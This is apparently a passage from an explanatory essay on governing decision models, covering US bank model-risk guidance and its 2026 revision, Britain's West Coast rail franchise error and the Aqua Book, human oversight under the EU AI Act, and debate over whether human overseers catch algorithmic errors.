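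The regulators wrote that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. A challenger needs a reason to look for faults, the skill to find them and enough standing to have them corrected. The lawyers who warned in 2014 that Robodebt's averaging might be unlawful were competent but lacked influence. A model's developers usually have the competence but little incentive to look for faults in their own work.

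Banks were to apply this idea through validation, a review of the whole model by people who generally had not built it, did not use it and had no stake in its approval. The regulators suggested giving validators separate reporting lines and tying their pay to the quality of their criticism. Validators were to examine the model's design, data, assumptions and test results, whether the bank had built the model or bought it. If they found significant faults, the bank was to fix them before using the model, except under very tight limits, or reject the model if the faults were too severe to fix. Banks also had to review every model at least once a year.

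The regulators did not think a model's users could challenge it adequately on their own. Users tend to question the parts of a model that affect their own results, and they are less likely to object to an error that benefits them. A trader whose bonus depends on taking large positions has little reason to complain about a model that underestimates the risk of those positions.

Banks also had to compare predictions with outcomes. The regulators noted that, for models that rely on expert judgement, this comparison helps to show how good the judgement is. Agencies without outcome data cannot run this test on an expert-trained model. Banks also had to track how often staff overrode a model and what happened when they did. Suppose a credit model gives certain applicants a 10% chance of default and advises against lending, but loan officers lend to 400 of them anyway. The model implies 40 defaults.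 If only 20 borrowers default, the officers know something that the model leaves out, and if 60 default, the officers are making the bank's decisions worse. Chance alone would seldom move the count by more than 12 either way, so a few hundred loans would be enough to teach the bank something useful.

### The 2026 revision

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced this guidance with a much shorter text, known as SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the term "effective challenge", which should still come from people with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. It also keeps the comparison with outcomes, including for models that rely on expert judgement, and the warning that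 several models may fail together if they share an assumption.

The revised guidance drops much of the earlier detail. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that the new text sets no schedule for validation and removes the board's yearly review of model policies. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, notes that it no longer discusses the analysis of overrides. The new text also has no equivalent of the 2011 instruction to reject a model with severe faults. The agencies now write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on organisational structure. This is partly sensible, since a separate department can do poor work. But an examiner can see from an organisation chart whether validators report to the developers'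 boss, while judging rigour takes an expert and a good deal of time.

The definition of a model is narrower too. It now covers only complex methods based on statistical, economic or financial theories. It excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and fixed rules not based on such theories. A calculation like Robodebt's averaging would probably be excluded. Someone still needs to check such calculations, even though errors in simple arithmetic are easy to find.

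The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though smaller banks that depend heavily on complex models may still need it. The Federal Reserve and the OCC set no asset threshold in 2011, and the FDIC set one at $1 billion when it adopted the guidance in 2017.

The agencies also state that failing to comply "will not result in supervisory criticism", but a footnote preserves their power to act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of models. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) words the promise slightly differently, saying that non-compliance "alone" will bring no criticism. An examiner can therefore still object to a dangerous model, but can't simply point to a missing validation report. The examiner has to show the danger, which is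 harder to do before a loss than after one.

### Why the regulators changed it, and who objected

In the cover letter to its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve cited fifteen years of supervisory experience, comments from the industry and advances in modelling. It wanted banks to fit their checks to the risk. Orrick adds that, according to the industry and the OCC, the old guidance had been applied more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. A bank that spends a month revalidating a formula that hardly affects its lending has less time to check the models that could ruin it.

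After a senator asked about SR 11-7 in 2019, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the guidance counted as a rule that the Federal Reserve should have submitted to Congress. That opinion may help explain why the agencies now insist so firmly that their guidance isn't binding.

Banks disagreed about the change. The Bank Policy Institute, their lobby group, wanted the old guidance repealed, arguing that outdated rules were delaying AI tools for detecting fraud and managing risk, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*. Senior model risk executives at the banks wanted to keep it, as Risk.net reported in *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’*. Both sides had a stake in the outcome, since validation costs the banks money and employs the executives'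 staff. When the agencies replaced the guidance, one such executive told Risk.net, in *Hopes, fears and ‘mass confusion’*, that nobody knew what to do.

The most disputed choice was to leave out generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which can take actions such as moving money. The agencies called both "novel and rapidly evolving" and told banks to rely on their general risk controls. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, published in American Banker, defends this choice, arguing that no fixed framework could keep up with the technology. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, also in American Banker, agrees that rules written for statistical models did not fit language models, but objects to removing a framework without replacing it. It argues that before the 2008 crisis, banks' models had produced wrong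 results with high confidence and had faced too little independent challenge.

The objection has merit because most of the 2011 questions don't depend on the technology. A validator can ask what a language model's advice is based on, who benefits from it and how often it has been right. But some of the methods need to change, because repeating last year's test gives a validator little information about a model that its supplier has since changed, and the same question can produce different answers on different days.

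The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) promised that the agencies would issue, "in the near future", a joint request for information on banks' use of AI. In May, RealClearMarkets' *Bank Regulatory Rules Perilously Bereft of AI Guidance* (2026) criticized the agencies for giving no timeline. In June, CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have published it by early December 2026. The FDIC has separately asked for comments on its examinations of banks' computer systems, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

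In the meantime, CNA reported that examiners were already asking banks where they used AI and whether they could switch it off. On 4 November the OCC published a framework for its examiners that covers generative and agentic AI under the government's new name for AI, "Super Intelligence". The OCC (2026) ranks systems by the harm they could do rather than by how advanced they are, so a simple program that can send payments may need more control than a sophisticated one that only drafts memos. OCC staff wrote the framework with the help of AI, and a person reviewed and approved it.

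Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) describes how examiners may consider whether human overseers have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene. This is close to the 2011 idea of competence and influence. But the framework creates no new requirements for banks and guides only the examiners of the OCC, one of the three agencies, so the critics have only part of what they asked for.

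### A rail contract and Britain's list of critical models

Britain's rules for government models came from a mistake in a rail franchise competition. In August 2012 the Department for Transport chose FirstGroup over Virgin to run the West Coast line between London and Glasgow. FirstGroup had offered more money over a contract of about 13 years, but it might fail to pay if passenger numbers were lower than expected. The department therefore required the company's owners to provide a loan facility to cover a shortfall.

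Officials sized the facility with a tool that their colleagues had built for another purpose. Its results were in 2010 prices, but officials read them as the actual sums that would fall due years later. At 2.5% inflation, a shortfall of £100 million in 2010 prices is £141 million in 2024, so a £100 million facility would be much too small. Officials also departed from the tool's results when they set the final sums, without having told bidders that they might. Both the faulty model and the officials' adjustment damaged the competition.

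The bidders had never received the tool, so they could not check it. Virgin went to court, and the department discovered its errors while preparing its defence. It cancelled the competition in October 2012, and parliament's Public Accounts Committee expected the cancellation to cost taxpayers at least £50 million. The effective challenge came from a losing bidder, which had an unusually strong incentive and could afford lawyers, unlike most people who receive a wrong benefit decision.

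The government then asked Nicholas Macpherson, the senior official at the Treasury, to find out how departments checked their other models. In his 2013 review, he counted more than 500 "business critical" models, whose errors could cause serious financial, legal or reputational damage. He recommended that each model have a named senior owner responsible for its quality, that departments publish lists of these models, and that the head of each department confirm every year that proper checks were in place. Publishing a list does not correct errors, but it lets people know which models they can ask to see.

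In 2015 the Treasury published the Aqua Book, which turned the review's principles into guidance. A commissioner requests the analysis and explains what decision it must serve, an analyst carries it out, and an analytical assurer checks that the analyst has tested it properly. The assurer should not be the analyst, and riskier models should have reviewers more independent of the analyst, up to outside experts. The revised edition adds an approver, who signs off the work.

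The Aqua Book separates verification, which checks that the model does what its specification requires, from validation, which checks that it suits the decision. The rail tool failed both. A spreadsheet check could have caught the confusion over prices, but somebody also had to ask whether a tool built for one purpose should set a bidder's guarantee. Sensitivity auditing includes similar questions about purpose, but the Aqua Book makes named people responsible for answering them.

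The National Audit Office, which audits the government for parliament, found in its 2022 report *Financial modelling in government* that practice had improved since 2013 but remained uneven. Some departments still did not publish up-to-date lists of their critical models. Auditors also found weak analysis of uncertainty, and decision-makers who relied on a single best estimate when the plausible range was wide. By then, the Aqua Book's guidance that analysts should explain uncertainty was seven years old. Departments can easily follow guidance to name a model's owner and obtain a signature, but getting them to give ministers a range instead of a single number seems much harder.

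### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding law, unlike the British and American guidance. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in decisions about welfare benefits, policing, asylum or access to education. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the person overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

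Article 26 adds that the agency using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under the Act as a whole, a welfare office can't assign oversight to a clerk who isn't allowed to disagree with the score. The Act would probably also prohibit an arrangement like Australia's aged-care tool, whose assessors can't change the result, if that tool counted as AI. The tool may not count, because the Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Conventional epidemic simulations, economic models and simple formulas may therefore fall outside the Act, even when important decisions depend on them.

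Awareness of automation bias is also a modest aim, because it doesn't by itself help anyone tell good advice from bad. Article 14 doesn't mention the opposite error of rejecting good advice.

These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as benefits and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Companies had argued that the technical standards they needed were late. Nobody can measure Article 14's effect until the duties begin.

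| | US banks, 2011 | US banks, 2026 | UK departments | EU high-risk AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Validators | Validators | Analytical assurer | The developer before sale, the user's overseers afterwards |
| Independence | No part in building or using the model | Enough to stay objective | Separate from the analyst, and further removed if risks are high | Most developers may assess themselves |
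| What they may see | Design, data, assumptions and tests | The same, though suppliers may withhold some of it | The analyst's model and records | Overseers see instructions and output, and authorities can demand more |
| Power to stop the model | The bank should reject a badly flawed one | Experts should have the standing to change it | The senior owner decides | Overseers can disregard it, and authorities can withdraw it |
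| Tracking of outcomes | Yes, including overrides | Yes, but overrides are no longer mentioned | Where data allow | The developer monitors performance |

The American and British rules mostly concern the model before and between decisions, while Article 14 concerns the person who receives each answer. An overseer can notice that one family's score seems wrong, but would struggle to notice that the developers chose the wrong outcome to predict, because that error affects every case and so none looks unusual. This may be one reason doctors did little to correct the health-cost scores. The AI Act also requires developers to document their choices and assess their data, which may help more than Article 14 in finding faulty assumptions.

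### Does a human overseer make bad models acceptable?

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, made the best-known case against such rules in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful".

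Green argues that all of these rules depend on people catching an algorithm's errors, though research such as the override experiments gives little reason to expect that they will. If so, a rule that allows a risky algorithm as long as someone supervises it offers little protection against the risk.

He also argues that the rule does harm by making the tool look legitimate. Instead of defending its score, an agency can reply that a person always makes the final decision. If a child dies, the screener who followed the score takes the blame, although the agency bought the tool and the developers chose what it predicts. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin had already accepted similar reasoning in 2016, when it let judges consider a secret commercial risk score in sentencing, provided that they received written warnings about its limits and did not treat it as decisive. The warnings helped make the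 score acceptable, but the court had no evidence that they would help judges spot its mistakes.

Green would move the burden of proof to the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to show that the decision is suitable for one and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's justification and could refuse to allow the algorithm.

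One reply is that the evidence does not show that oversight always fails. About a tenth of the bail judges did better than the algorithm. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* lists what an overseer needs to succeed: enough power over the system, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and suitable intentions. Green could accept nearly all of this, since he asks agencies for evidence that oversight works and would allow it where they have that evidence. The dispute is mainly about what to do when there is no evidence, as is usually the case. His opponents would use the algorithm with a human overseer while researchers find out whether the oversight works, whereas Green would not use the algorithm until they have.

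Other defenders point out that a person does more than correct errors. Someone whose care funding has been cut may want an official who can listen, give reasons and take responsibility, even if that official's decisions are no more accurate on average. The Australian Ombudsman's call for an override rests partly on this argument. It supports giving people an official to appeal to, but not relying on that official to catch the model's mistakes. Agencies that use the argument should say which of the two they are promising.

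Removing the requirement might also lead to more automation rather than better models. Robodebt became far more harmful once the agency stopped having staff look for other evidence. The EU's Court of Justice has dealt with the opposite danger, a human who approves everything. It ruled in 2023 that a credit agency's score could itself count as an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it, so a company can't escape the law on automated decisions just by having an employee give final approval.

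Johann Laux of the University of Oxford accepts that human overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. He proposes building distrust of them into the institutions, for example through limited terms, collective decisions and review by others. This answers part of Green's criticism, but the British experience suggests caution about adding another reviewer. Departments had model owners, assurers and annual statements, and auditors still found ministers relying on single numbers. Green's public reviews could become a formality in the same way, especially in a small county where nobody on the council can question a statistician.

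### Compliance and results

No published study appears to show that any of these regimes reduced the number of wrong decisions. The available figures count activities, such as models listed or validations completed. A bank that validated all 100 of its models and changed none would have a better compliance record than one that validated 60 and corrected serious faults in 15. The first bank's models may be good, or its validators may be afraid to object. The 2011 guidance suggested looking at actual cases in which validation led a bank to change a model, which is more informative. But this still doesn't measure whether losses fell, and a correction can be mistaken.

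A bank with a validation process can still approve a dangerous model. In January 2012, nine months after the American guidance appeared, JPMorgan Chase approved a new model for estimating how much one of its trading offices could lose on a bad day. The new model roughly halved the estimate, and over the following months the office lost more than $6 billion.

The bank's own investigation found that reviewers had approved the model after limited testing, while the office was pressing them to finish. Staff ran the model by copying figures between spreadsheets by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 4 to 6, the change of 2 is 40% of the average but only 20% of the sum, so the error made markets look half as volatile as they were. The bank's reviewers were competent enough to find this error, but the people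 who wanted the lower number had more influence.

This case shows that an outsider can conclude little from the fact that a model was reviewed. It doesn't show that the guidance was useless. The guidance was new, we can't tell from one failure how many others validators prevented, and the OCC was able to cite the bank's weak control of models when it took action in 2013.

Researchers could learn more by comparing banks that came under the rules at different times. The Federal Reserve and the OCC introduced the guidance in 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. If validation works, loss forecasts should have improved earlier at banks under the first two agencies than at similar banks under the FDIC. The comparison would be imperfect because some FDIC banks probably followed the guidance before they had to, and few small banks publish their forecasts, though the agencies have much better records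 than outsiders do. The agencies could also save each bank's forecasts from before and after April 2026 and check in a few years whether the banks that cut back on validation made larger errors.
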